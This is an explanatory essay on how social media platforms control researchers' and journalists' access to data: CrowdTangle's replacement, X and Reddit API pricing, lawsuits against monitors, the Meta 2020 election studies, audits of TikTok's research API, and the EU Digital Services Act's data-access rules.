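Meta's best argument for the clean room is privacy, and it has become stronger as the library has grown. Someone with 100 followers is much more like an ordinary private person than a senator. If anyone could download the posts and comments of millions of such people, stalkers and hostile governments could use the data too, and a user who later deleted an embarrassing post could not delete the copies others had downloaded. CrowdTangle mostly avoided this problem by leaving such people out.

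The argument does not justify keeping newsrooms away from the posts of politicians and large publishers. Meta already separates big accounts from small ones when it decides what approved researchers may download. It could use the same line to give newsrooms a tool limited to prominent accounts, which is roughly what CrowdTangle was. European law doesn't stand in the way either, since a duty to admit researchers does not oblige Meta to turn reporters away. (The European Commission had its own doubts, and in April 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta partly because it saw no adequate replacement for CrowdTangle.)

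Monitors often need quick access to posts more than they need a large database. Suppose a false story about a polling station begins to spread ten days before a vote. With CrowdTangle, a local reporter who had an account could see the same afternoon which pages were pushing it. A reporter without access to the library would have to find a university team with access and persuade it to drop other work, because applying would take four to six weeks and the election would be over by then. Researchers must also apply again if their project changes substantially, which suits a three-year study of vaccine rumours much better than a newsroom whose subjects change every week.

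The library's most important new figure, the number of views on a post, had a similar weakness at first. In 2024 the count could be up to 17 days old, according to Meta's documentation at the time, and some newer posts had none. If a story broke ten days before a vote, researchers might not have learned its reach until after polling day, even though Meta had criticised CrowdTangle for not showing reach. Meta reduced the delay in November 2024.

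Having fewer users also makes errors harder to catch. When Roose published his daily list, other CrowdTangle users could run the same search, and Facebook's staff checked the list and found it accurate. Someone who doubts a chart made with the library's data needs approved access to repeat the analysis. Giglietto said in 2024 that nobody could run an account like Roose's from the library, because it limits automatic exports.

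In March 2024 several hundred researchers had access to the library. Clegg hoped for many more, and Meta planned to add 1,000 fact-checkers by the end of that month. Silverman doubted that academics could replace the people who were losing CrowdTangle, telling Platformer that "the academic stuff is just too slow." Meta had given some academics data on the 2020 US election, but their first papers did not appear until July 2023. Still, Silverman called the outcome "a trade I'm actually happy with", because the law now requires other large platforms to share data, including some that had never done so. This helps researchers but does little for commercial newsrooms on deadline.

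Meta suggested that news organisations use the statistics in its Business Suite or pay for a monitoring service, and named NewsWhip, Hootsuite, Meltwater, Sprout Social and Cision. A newsroom can still monitor Facebook through one of these services if it can afford the subscription and the service collects the posts the newsroom needs.

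## High prices, restrictive terms and lawsuits on social platforms

Meta decides who may search Facebook, while X, formerly Twitter, sells its posts to almost anyone who can pay. Until 2023 it gave them to academics for free, which made it the favourite platform for research on online debate. WIRED's *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* counted more than 17,500 academic papers based on Twitter data between 2020 and early 2023. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and within four months it announced that it would end free access.

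### How limits decide what a study can measure

A provider can limit how many requests a program sends per minute and how many posts it retrieves per month, and can also charge for each post or request. The collection time depends on whichever limit is tighter:

time = the larger of N ÷ (k × r) and N ÷ Q

Here N is the number of posts a team needs, k is the number of posts returned per request, r is the number of requests allowed per month and Q is the monthly quota of posts. Twitter's old academic search returned up to 500 posts per request and allowed 300 requests every 15 minutes. Collecting ten million posts therefore took 20,000 requests, or about 17 hours. With a quota of one million posts a month, the same collection would take ten months, however fast the connection.

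A small quota is enough for some questions. With 10,000 randomly chosen posts, a researcher can estimate the share of a platform's posts that are about an election to within about one percentage point. That margin does not apply to search results, which are not a random sample. But if only one post in 10,000 contains a particular false claim, a random sample of 10,000 will include one example on average and has a 37 percent chance of including none. Finding the account that started a rumour requires nearly all the posts about it.

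Slow collection also misses posts that disappear. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), a test of Twitter's academic API, found that the API gave very good samples but that the number of available tweets fell significantly over time. Someone who collects abusive tweets months after they were posted might mainly be studying how well Twitter removed them.

### How Twitter ended free academic access

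Twitter opened its first API in September 2006. From 2021, approved academics could search public tweets back to 2006. Their quota was about 10 million tweets a month, according to Reuters reporter Sheila Dang. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) gives 100 million. That figure probably refers to a free live stream of one percent of all tweets, because a ten percent sample came to roughly a billion a month. The stream did not include past tweets, so 10 million is the better figure for most studies.

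In February 2023 Twitter announced that free access to its API would end within a week. It postponed the deadline several times and published new prices on 29 March. The free tier now let programs post tweets but not read them. The Basic tier let them read 10,000 tweets for $100 a month, according to Twitter's announcement, reproduced in *New Twitter API Tiers* (2023). Twitter later added a Pro tier at $5,000 for a million tweets, according to *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025). Enterprise packages started at $42,000 a month for 50 million tweets, according to BetaNews' *New pricing for Twitter API access is astonishingly expensive*, and went up to $210,000.

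The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an international group of researchers and journalists, protested the new tiers in an open letter that Nieman Lab printed. The coalition pointed out that the tiers would rule out studying even the 535 members of the US Congress, since the Basic quota allowed fewer than 19 tweets per member per month. Twitter had previously sold researchers the ten percent sample at a low price, while the largest Enterprise package offered a fifth as many tweets for about 400 times as much.

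The change interrupted research on Twitter's own conduct. For *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), researchers identified advertisements using a field that named the application used to post each tweet. Partway through data collection, they lost both their free access and that field. Paying for the tweets would not have restored the field.

### The cost of ten million posts

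By January 2026 X had started charging customers for each item they retrieve. In July it charged half a cent per post and one cent per user profile. It capped these purchases at two million posts a month in January and had raised the cap to three million by late November. Customers who want more must negotiate an Enterprise contract.

X's developer terms followed in April, when the company replaced its $5,000 monthly plan and its $200 Basic plan, which had doubled from its original price, with pay-per-use pricing. According to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), X intends the new pricing for hobbyists, commercial prototypes and apps with few users. The description does not mention research.

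| Terms | Monthly limit on posts | Cost of 10 million posts | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter academic access, until 2023 | 10 million | Free | About 17 hours |
| Basic, 2023 | 10,000 | $100,000 | About 83 years |
| Pro, 2023 | 1 million | $50,000 | About 10 months |
| Smallest Enterprise package, 2023 | 50 million | $42,000, or $504,000 with a year's commitment | Within a month |
| X pay-per-use, late 2026 | 3 million | $50,000 at July's price | Just over 3 months |

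For large studies, the 2026 price per post is the same as the Pro price of 2023. The $50,000 covers only the posts. If two million different people wrote them, retrieving their profiles would add $20,000. X gives some of the money back to large customers as credits for the AI models of its sister business, xAI, but these credits cannot be spent on posts.

Small studies have become much more affordable. If each member of Congress posts five times a day, collecting all their posts costs about $400 a month. In 2023, this would have required the $5,000 tier. X also charges a cent or less for a request that only counts the posts matching a search. A newsroom can therefore check cheaply whether a rumour is growing, but it must pay for the posts themselves to find out who is spreading it.

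### Reddit and the loss of Pushshift

Reddit began charging a few months after Twitter, with a very different pricing scheme. From July 2023 it charged apps that exceeded its free limits $0.24 per 1,000 requests, and it kept non-commercial use free up to 100 requests a minute. The charges still led popular apps to close. Christian Selig shut down his Reddit app, Apollo, after calculating that he would owe about $20 million a year.

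The price was hardly an obstacle for a researcher. One request can return 100 posts, so ten million posts need 100,000 requests. These would cost $24 at the commercial rate, or nothing under the free allowance, and take about 17 hours. Finding the posts is harder, because Reddit's lists stop after roughly the latest 1,000 entries. A researcher cannot, for example, page back to everything a busy forum published about vaccines in 2021.

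Pushshift, an archive that Jason Baumgartner started in 2015, solved this problem by copying posts as they appeared. By April 2019 it held more than 5.6 billion comments and 650 million other posts, which researchers could search by date and keyword or download by the month. In May 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to new data, saying that Pushshift had broken the API's terms. The two sides later agreed to reopen Pushshift, but only for Reddit's volunteer moderators to use in moderating their forums. This left most researchers with old copies and unofficial archives.

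Reddit had a fair privacy complaint about Pushshift, since an outside archive can keep a post after its author has deleted it. Reddit could have asked Pushshift to remove deleted posts promptly and continue serving approved researchers. Instead, it restricted access to moderators, which ended the archive's main use in scholarship.

In 2024 Reddit started a trial of its own programme, Reddit for Researchers, for lead researchers doing non-commercial work at accredited universities. Since November 2025 it has also required new users to get approval for its ordinary API, which developers could previously join on their own. An academic with an approved project may still pay nothing, but a journalist without a university post needs Reddit to make an exception.

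### How much research the changes disrupted

When Twitter announced its prices, the Coalition asked researchers which projects the prices would endanger. Researchers named more than 250, plus at least 76 long-term efforts such as dashboards and software that other people used. One of these efforts was Botometer, a public tool for judging whether an account was automated. The answers were predictions, and researchers gave them while campaigning against the prices.

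The Coalition surveyed researchers again in September 2023, this time at Reuters' request. Dang reports that it emailed its more than 300 members and several academic mailing lists. The 167 respondents described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 projects were continuing, though some of those researchers expected trouble getting new data. Most respondents blamed the API changes for cancelling or pausing their work.

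The survey is good evidence that the new prices stopped projects, including one on child safety. It cannot show what proportion of all Twitter research stopped, because people whose work had collapsed had more reason to reply, and a survey emailed through several mailing lists has no reliable response rate. The Coalition was also a party to the dispute. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, sat on one of the committees that had signed the Coalition's open letter. Notes published at snurb.info on a 2024 conference talk mention 168 research groups and report that about 60 percent of projects stalled, ended or moved. The notes almost certainly describe the same survey, so they don't independently confirm it.

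Counts of published papers don't depend on who chooses to reply. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The annual number had grown by a median of 25 percent a year, then fell by 13 percent after Twitter began charging. At the usual growth rate, there would have been about 44 percent more papers than there were. That figure probably overstates the loss, since the pandemic had produced a burst of studies that was likely to fade anyway. But many papers published in 2024 used data collected before the cutoff, and Murtfeldt and colleagues expect the number to fall further.

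Other counts suggest that prices were only part of the cause. Smith and colleagues found that Twitter's share of urban research started to fall in 2022, before the charges were introduced in February 2023. They mention declining interest in the platform as another possible reason. According to a summary of *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, which covers 59 journals, a broader plateau and decline also began in 2022.

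These counts leave out work that never becomes a paper. Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame told Dang that his team was "flying blind" as it tried to track information operations linked to China. Researchers also said they could no longer trace false claims as they spread after the Hamas attack of October 2023. A team that gets the posts later may still publish a paper about such an event, but too late to help anyone judge the claims at the time.

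### Contracts that limit what researchers may do

Even researchers who can afford the data must accept conditions on its use. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that Meta forbids researchers from linking its data with outside datasets without written approval, and that TikTok bars combining its research data with outside information about individual users. TikTok's rule protects users from researchers who might match their posts to an address, but it also blocks studies that ask volunteers how they voted and compare the answers with what they saw on TikTok, even if the volunteers agree.

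Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already had, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). The *i* newspaper reported in May 2023 that Twitter demanded this of institutions whose contracts for bulk data were ending, and wanted screenshots as proof of deletion.

A requirement to delete all collected posts when a contract ends destroys the evidence behind published results. It goes further than a requirement to delete posts that their authors have deleted, which has an obvious purpose. Researchers usually handled Twitter's sharing rules by publishing only the ID numbers of the tweets they had used, so that others could retrieve the text through the API. At X's 2026 price, checking a study of ten million posts this way would cost $50,000, and posts that had since disappeared would still be missing.

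The alternative is scraping, or using a program to copy posts from the website. In September 2023, X banned scraping without written permission. In November 2024, it added fixed damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in 24 hours. Under that clause, a researcher who scraped ten million posts in one day would owe $150,000, three times the cost of buying them through the API. Staying under a million posts in any 24 hours would avoid the fixed damages but still break the ban.

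It is less clear that such bans apply to people without an account. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms at the time did not prevent the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. That helps monitors only where a platform shows its posts to logged-out visitors, and X shows them very little. (In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.)

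### Meta and the NYU Ad Observatory

In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) wanted to know whom political advertisers were targeting on Facebook. Facebook's public ad library did not give the full targeting details, so their project, the Ad Observatory, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they had seen each one. Thousands of people installed it.

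That October, weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to shut the project down and delete their data, because its terms banned automated collection. They refused. On 3 August 2021 the company disabled their personal accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and to the official ad library's API.

Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had imposed the settlement in 2019 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. By the day after Facebook disabled the accounts, a spokesperson had acknowledged that the settlement did not require it to act against the researchers. On 5 August an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the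 settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

The extension raised a real question about consent, because a volunteer can agree to share what is on the screen but cannot agree for other people who appear there. Facebook said the extension had collected information about users who had not installed it, and later explained that these users were advertisers, whose names and ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect volunteers' personal posts or information about their friends. Facebook could reasonably have asked for an independent security review, but the available evidence did not justify ending the project.

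Three years earlier, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had asked Facebook for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research with account bans or lawsuits. Facebook had not given one. Without that promise, researchers studying a platform can lose their accounts for breaking the platform's own rules. Outside testers of AI models face the same risk.

### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

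In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had accused the company of profiting from hateful accounts. For one report, CCDH had scraped tweets from ten accounts that the platform had reinstated. X also accused CCDH of using another organisation's login to get data from Brandwatch, a company that sells social media analysis. X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars.

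X sued mainly for breach of contract and unauthorised access to data, not for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. On 25 March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, partly under a California law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

The reasoning on damages could protect other monitors. If scraping had slowed X's servers, X might have claimed the cost of dealing with it. But the advertisers left because of what CCDH published, and Breyer would not let X use a contract claim to recover losses caused by speech. If other courts agree, a nonprofit that scrapes a few thousand posts is unlikely to owe millions for publishing an embarrassing report. The ruling did not establish a general right to scrape, and a platform could still sue over harm to its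 systems or close a researcher's account.

X appealed, and on 30 September 2026 judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments about reviving its claims against CCDH and a second nonprofit. The judges appeared sceptical, according to *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026). One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, though judges' questions are only a rough guide to how they will rule.

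By then CCDH had been defending itself for more than three years. A university or charity with less money might well have withdrawn its report in the first month. The Coalition sent out its survey about six weeks after X sued, and 104 of the 167 respondents said they were worried about legal action over their data or findings. The legal risk was part of the reason one respondent had switched from X to another platform for a study of how people discuss rape.

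### Which restrictions the platforms' reasons would justify

Privacy is the platforms' best reason for limiting some kinds of access. A Cambridge University academic, Aleksandr Kogan, built the Cambridge Analytica quiz, so platforms can't assume that academics will behave well. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, but Facebook's API at the time let it collect their friends' information too. Facebook severely restricted that API in 2018, and *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes the damage to social media research.

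Kogan's conduct is a good argument for vetting researchers, keeping private profiles out of bulk data and punishing anyone who passes data on. It does not justify a high price, because a consultancy with $50,000 can still buy posts that a doctoral student can't afford.

When Twitter announced its charges, Musk gave a different reason. In a post quoted by Social Media Today, he said that scammers were abusing the free API because it had no identity checks, and that charging $100 a month with verification would "clean things up greatly". But the free tier that Twitter then introduced let programs post. *New Twitter API Tiers* points out that this made little sense as a way to stop bots. Some bots have to read posts before replying to them, so verifying readers was reasonable. However, Twitter already vetted academic applicants, so it did not need to charge them thousands of dollars to learn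 who they were.

Serving data costs money, and a single careless program can send millions of requests, which justifies rate limits and a charge that roughly covers the expense. X does not publish its costs, but Reddit's commercial rate offers a rough comparison. Ten million posts requested in full batches cost $24 at that rate and $50,000 from X. Server expenses are unlikely to explain a price about two thousand times higher, even if Reddit's rate covers only a small part of its costs. A former Twitter employee told Dang that the company ended free academic access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs after Musk's takeover.

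Selling data to AI developers has since given platforms another reason to guard it. Before going public in 2024, Reddit told investors that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total. Unlimited free downloads would undercut that business, especially if a company could get the posts through a friendly university. Reddit can reasonably charge AI developers and forbid researchers to resell posts or train commercial models on them. Since June 2025, X's developer agreement has similarly prohibited customers from using its posts to train large AI models. A university bound by that rule is not competing with X's data sales or with xAI, so the value of posts for AI training does not justify charging it the same half-cent as a start-up.

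## When the provider chooses the researchers and the data

Researchers who buy or scrape posts cannot learn from them what would have happened if the platform had ranked them differently. Only the platform can run that experiment, so academics who want one have to work with the company they are studying. Meta has let some academics do this and publish whatever they found. But even a company that censors nothing can distort the overall body of research by deciding who may study what.

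### How permission biases the results

In an invented example, researchers propose 100 studies of a platform, 30 of which would find a fault. The platform approves only 10 of those 30 but 60 of the other 70, and lets all the approved researchers publish. Faults appear in 10 of the 70 finished studies, or 14 percent, although 30 percent of the proposed studies would have found one.

The same calculation works for any numbers:

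share of finished studies that find a fault = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the share of proposed studies that would find a fault, a is the fraction of those studies that the platform admits, and b is the fraction of the other studies that it admits. Admitting more studies does not help if the ratio of a to b stays the same. With 1,000 proposals, readers would have 700 finished studies, and 14 percent of them would still report a fault, but readers would probably be more confident in that figure.

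A reviewer could check all 70 studies without finding a mistake, because the evidence of bias lies in the 30 studies the platform refused, 20 of which would have exposed a fault. The platform may not have meant to hide anything. If, to protect privacy, it refuses every request for posts from private groups, and false stories spread mainly in those groups, the published studies will make false stories look rarer than they are. An AI developer can cause the same bias by deciding which outside evaluators may test its models.

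Researchers who depend on a company may also become more cautious. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, compare platforms with the food industry, where scientists can study a product without the manufacturer's help. Even there, most industry-sponsored studies of sugary drinks found no effect on excess weight or type 2 diabetes, while nearly all the independent studies found a link. Small favours can make researchers feel indebted without noticing. Researchers who will need the same company's data for their next paper have a further reason to avoid awkward questions.

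This evidence is indirect because the drinks studies concern money rather than data. Heiss and Freiling call for reviews comparing platform research done with and without the industry, which would test whether the same gap exists there.

### The Facebook and Instagram election study

Facebook (2020) announced that its researchers would work with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them.

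The supplement to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, one of the project's papers, describes who controlled each part of the research. Meta paid the research costs, recruited most of the participants and collected the data from its platforms. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw records into usable tables. The academics reviewed that code, then worked inside Meta's system on data without names.

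The academics took no money from Meta for the project. For each paper, named academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. They preregistered the plans, filing them with an outside archive in advance so that nobody could quietly change what the study measured once results came in. Meta gave up any right to block a paper because of its findings, and could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet legal duties. In the paper on deceptive networks, Meta asked for clearer wording about its policies on disabling and deleting accounts.

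The main experiments compared users whose accounts the researchers had altered with users whose accounts they had left alone:

| What the researchers changed | Users in the experiment | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No measurable effect on eight political attitudes |
| Had some users deactivate their accounts | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Less political participation |
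| Removed political ads | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No detectable effects |
| Removed posts from untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 | 3 months | No measurable effect on ten outcomes per platform |

In the first of these, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had Facebook rank posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Such posts made up 36 percent of what these users saw, compared with 54 percent in the control group. The results rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight attitudes, which is 2.4 points on a 100-point scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points.

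*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* covers the deactivated accounts, and *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covers the ads. One other experiment showed users the newest posts first, and another removed reshared posts. Neither reduced polarisation, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

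Meta and the academics presented the first four papers quite differently. Nick Clegg said on Meta's behalf that they added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation, though few people had claimed that they did. The academics' summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), began by saying that algorithms are extremely influential in what people experience on the platforms. The journal *Science*, which published three of the papers, also objected to Clegg's interpretation. The experiments are strong evidence that changing a feed for three months has little effect on the attitudes of people who agree to take part, but they cannot show how a decade of Facebook has affected a country.

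### Michael Wagner's verdict

The project also appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as its independent observer, or rapporteur. He sat in on 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other partnerships should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

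The choice of people is one reason. Stroud and Tucker came to Meta on the recommendation of the founders of Social Science One, a body that arranges partnerships between companies and academics. They then recruited fellow members, and nearly everyone said yes, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Meta had no veto over the team, but Wagner said one could argue that it had already vetted these people. Nine of the 19 academics who declared their interests for the deceptive-networks paper had received research grants from Meta. But Wagner also said the team included long-standing critics of the platforms.

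Refusing Meta's money also limited which researchers could take part. The academics needed other funds for research assistants and even a public relations firm, and scholars in many countries could not have found that money.

Meta also turned down academics who wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation. The experiments could therefore show only what happened when Facebook removed or weakened something it already had. A regulator would probably most like to know whether a better design would help, and the experiments could not answer that.

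The clearest dispute over variables was about data on who follows whom, which one team requested and Meta refused to provide. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

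Meta's researchers also influenced the order of the papers. They told Wagner they expected the experiments on feeds to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. They had good practical reasons, since experiments are easier to analyse and to publish in prestigious journals. But this delayed a paper mapping the whole flow of political information on Facebook, and the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not the problem. Other papers from the project were still appearing in 2026.

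### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

In September 2024, four years after the experiments began, Bagchi, Menczer and other outside researchers pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had altered its usual feed while the academics were using it for comparison. They criticised the experiment that showed users the newest posts first, which had reported that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the usual feed. The experiment's paper did not mention that, around the election, Facebook had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

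Bagchi and colleagues found the effect in a separate dataset that Facebook gave to academics, which recorded how often users viewed links to news sites. The share of views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24 percent during a period that began on 3 November and overlapped with much of the experiment.

A rough calculation suggests that without a 24 percent cut, Facebook's ranking would have reduced untrustworthy posts by 22 percent, instead of 41, relative to the newest-first feed. For every 100 units of such posts in the newest-first feed, Facebook's usual feed had 59, and without the cut it would have had 78. The real difference is probably smaller, because the measures were in force for only a little over half of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. The measures may also have affected the newest-first feed.

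Even the timing is uncertain, since Meta has never published the full list of measures. Dean Jackson helped write a leaked memo for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Jackson (2024) notes in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* that the memo describes only 12 of the 63. One measure pushed down posts with keywords linked to voter fraud. Facebook switched it off on 30 November and restored it after the attack. The comparison feed therefore changed more than once during the experiment.

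The original authors replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and they stood by their overall conclusions. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

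The authors' reply is fair but incomplete. The criticism also barely weakens their finding on attitudes, because the emergency measures made the two feeds more different and people's views still did not measurably change. There is no evidence that Meta adopted the measures to influence the study, and the disputed election gave it an obvious reason to act. But a reader of the original paper could easily have mistaken an emergency feed for Facebook's normal one.

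The measures matter more for the experiment on untrustworthy sources, which Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reported in July 2026 in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney points out in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the researchers were trying to remove posts that Facebook was already pushing down for everybody. He adds that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

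Rizoiu also objects to how the study defined its main variable. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, and in January 2020 those partners published only about 300 checks in the United States. By this measure, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, though for the most exposed 2.5 percent of users they supplied most of the political and social posts from pages and groups. Sources the fact-checkers had missed counted as trustworthy, so users could have seen a good deal more from untrustworthy sources than the study measured.

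### The missing half of Facebook's US users

The dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used came from an earlier project with Social Science One and had once contained a serious error. Researchers had been using it to study misinformation for about two years when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) disclosed that it covered only about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had left out people who did not engage with political pages enough to reveal their leanings.

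Suppose unreliable sites supply 4 percent of the links seen by politically active users and 1 percent of those seen by everyone else. If both groups see the same number of links, the true share is 2.5 percent, but the faulty dataset would have shown 4 percent. The error in this invented example makes Facebook look worse, which is one reason to think the real error was an accident. It would still have misled researchers, who might never have found it by analyzing the dataset alone, however carefully.

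Andrew Feinberg reported in *The Independent* that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the fault when the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Giglietto could compare them only because Facebook had released two sets of numbers on the same subject. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a similar overlap, but wrote in 2024 that Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022.

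### Checking TikTok's research API

TikTok opened a research API in 2023, and outside researchers have since found many gaps in it. The simplest check is to count the videos it returns. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that the API returned 577,517 videos for requests that should have produced more than a million. According to TikTok's documentation, deleted and private videos can cause a shortfall, but a count alone cannot show whether they account for all the missing videos.

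*Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared TikTok's API with the public site. It found that the API omitted some videos anyone could watch, according to *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of three ways to collect TikTok data.

For *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues started with about 260,000 videos from lists that TikTok users had donated. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The researchers scraped those videos' web pages and found that about 36 percent had disappeared or become private. They also found that one unavailable video in a batch of 100 could make the API omit public videos from the same batch. By submitting the videos in new batches and then one at a time, they recovered about 12,000. The API still returned nothing for roughly 32,000 public videos, one in eight of the original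 sample.

The missing videos were not a random sample. They included nearly 10,000 advertisements and 32 of TikTok's own videos. One of those 32, with more than 30 million views, showed TikTok's chief executive responding to a proposed US ban. The API also returned nothing from 163 accounts. Ninety were listed as Canadian, and TikTok openly excludes Canada. The researchers could not fully explain the other 73. Anyone using the API to study advertising or TikTok's own political messages would have missed much of the evidence.

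Entrena-Serrano and colleagues could see these gaps because they already had a list of videos to look for. A researcher who searches the API for a hashtag has no such list and will probably never know what is missing. *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026), which checked the API against videos collected by hand, also found that minor changes to the criteria for including accounts could shift the number of videos disproportionately.

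TikTok agreed to discuss the audit with Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, but had given no public explanation by the time they published. The researchers set up a public page that checks ten missing videos every day, so that others can tell a general fault from a problem with their own account. Even a complete API could not show which videos TikTok recommended to whom, because it works independently of user accounts.

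### Which safeguards help

Preregistration prevents a team, or a company working with it, from dropping an outcome because the result is embarrassing. It does not cover changes the company makes to its own product during the study. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms. A dated public log of such changes would have let readers of the 2023 paper see the overlap immediately.

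A promise to let researchers publish without a veto is essential, but it protects only studies the company has allowed to start. In the invented example, every finished study was published, and the result was still wrong. A public list of refused proposals, with reasons, would help more. Readers might notice that most refusals concerned the same kind of data, and other researchers could try to answer some of the questions in those proposals by other means.

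Outside audits work well when there is something independent to compare with the provider's data. If a TikTok video is missing from that data, researchers can look for it in a browser. They can also use surveys, as Nyhan and colleagues did to compare Facebook's estimates of users' politics with what participants said about themselves. Outsiders can't check posts in closed groups or view counts this way, including the view counts in the Meta Content Library. Audits that depend on scraping may also break the platform's terms.

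None of these safeguards can reveal a study that nobody proposed. A researcher who expects a refusal, or who doesn't want to annoy the company before applying again, may choose another question, leaving no rejected proposal to count.

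## Getting platform data by law or without the platform

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's (EU's) main law on online services, requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content, threats to elections or harm to children. It covers services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission had designated about 25 of these services by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk. One was ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine because the act has no category for AI services.

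### Public data and internal data

Article 40(12), in force since 2023, covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Researchers apply to the platform itself, which must give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. Meta uses its Content Library to comply, and TikTok uses its research API.

Article 40(4) covers internal data, and a national regulator decides who gets it. This route opened on 29 October 2025, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. The regulation's examples of data researchers might request include who is connected to whom, what individual users saw, the results of a platform's own experiments and logs of changes to its moderation systems. During the 2020 election study, Meta refused to give one team data on who follows whom. Under the new rules, a regulator would judge such a request.

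### One request from start to finish

Suppose a team at the University of Vienna wants to know whether Instagram recommends posts about extreme dieting to teenagers, and whether Meta's own experiments have found a way to reduce this. Meta must publish a catalogue of its internal data, but the catalogue doesn't have to be complete. The team may ask for data that isn't listed, though they would have to guess that it exists.

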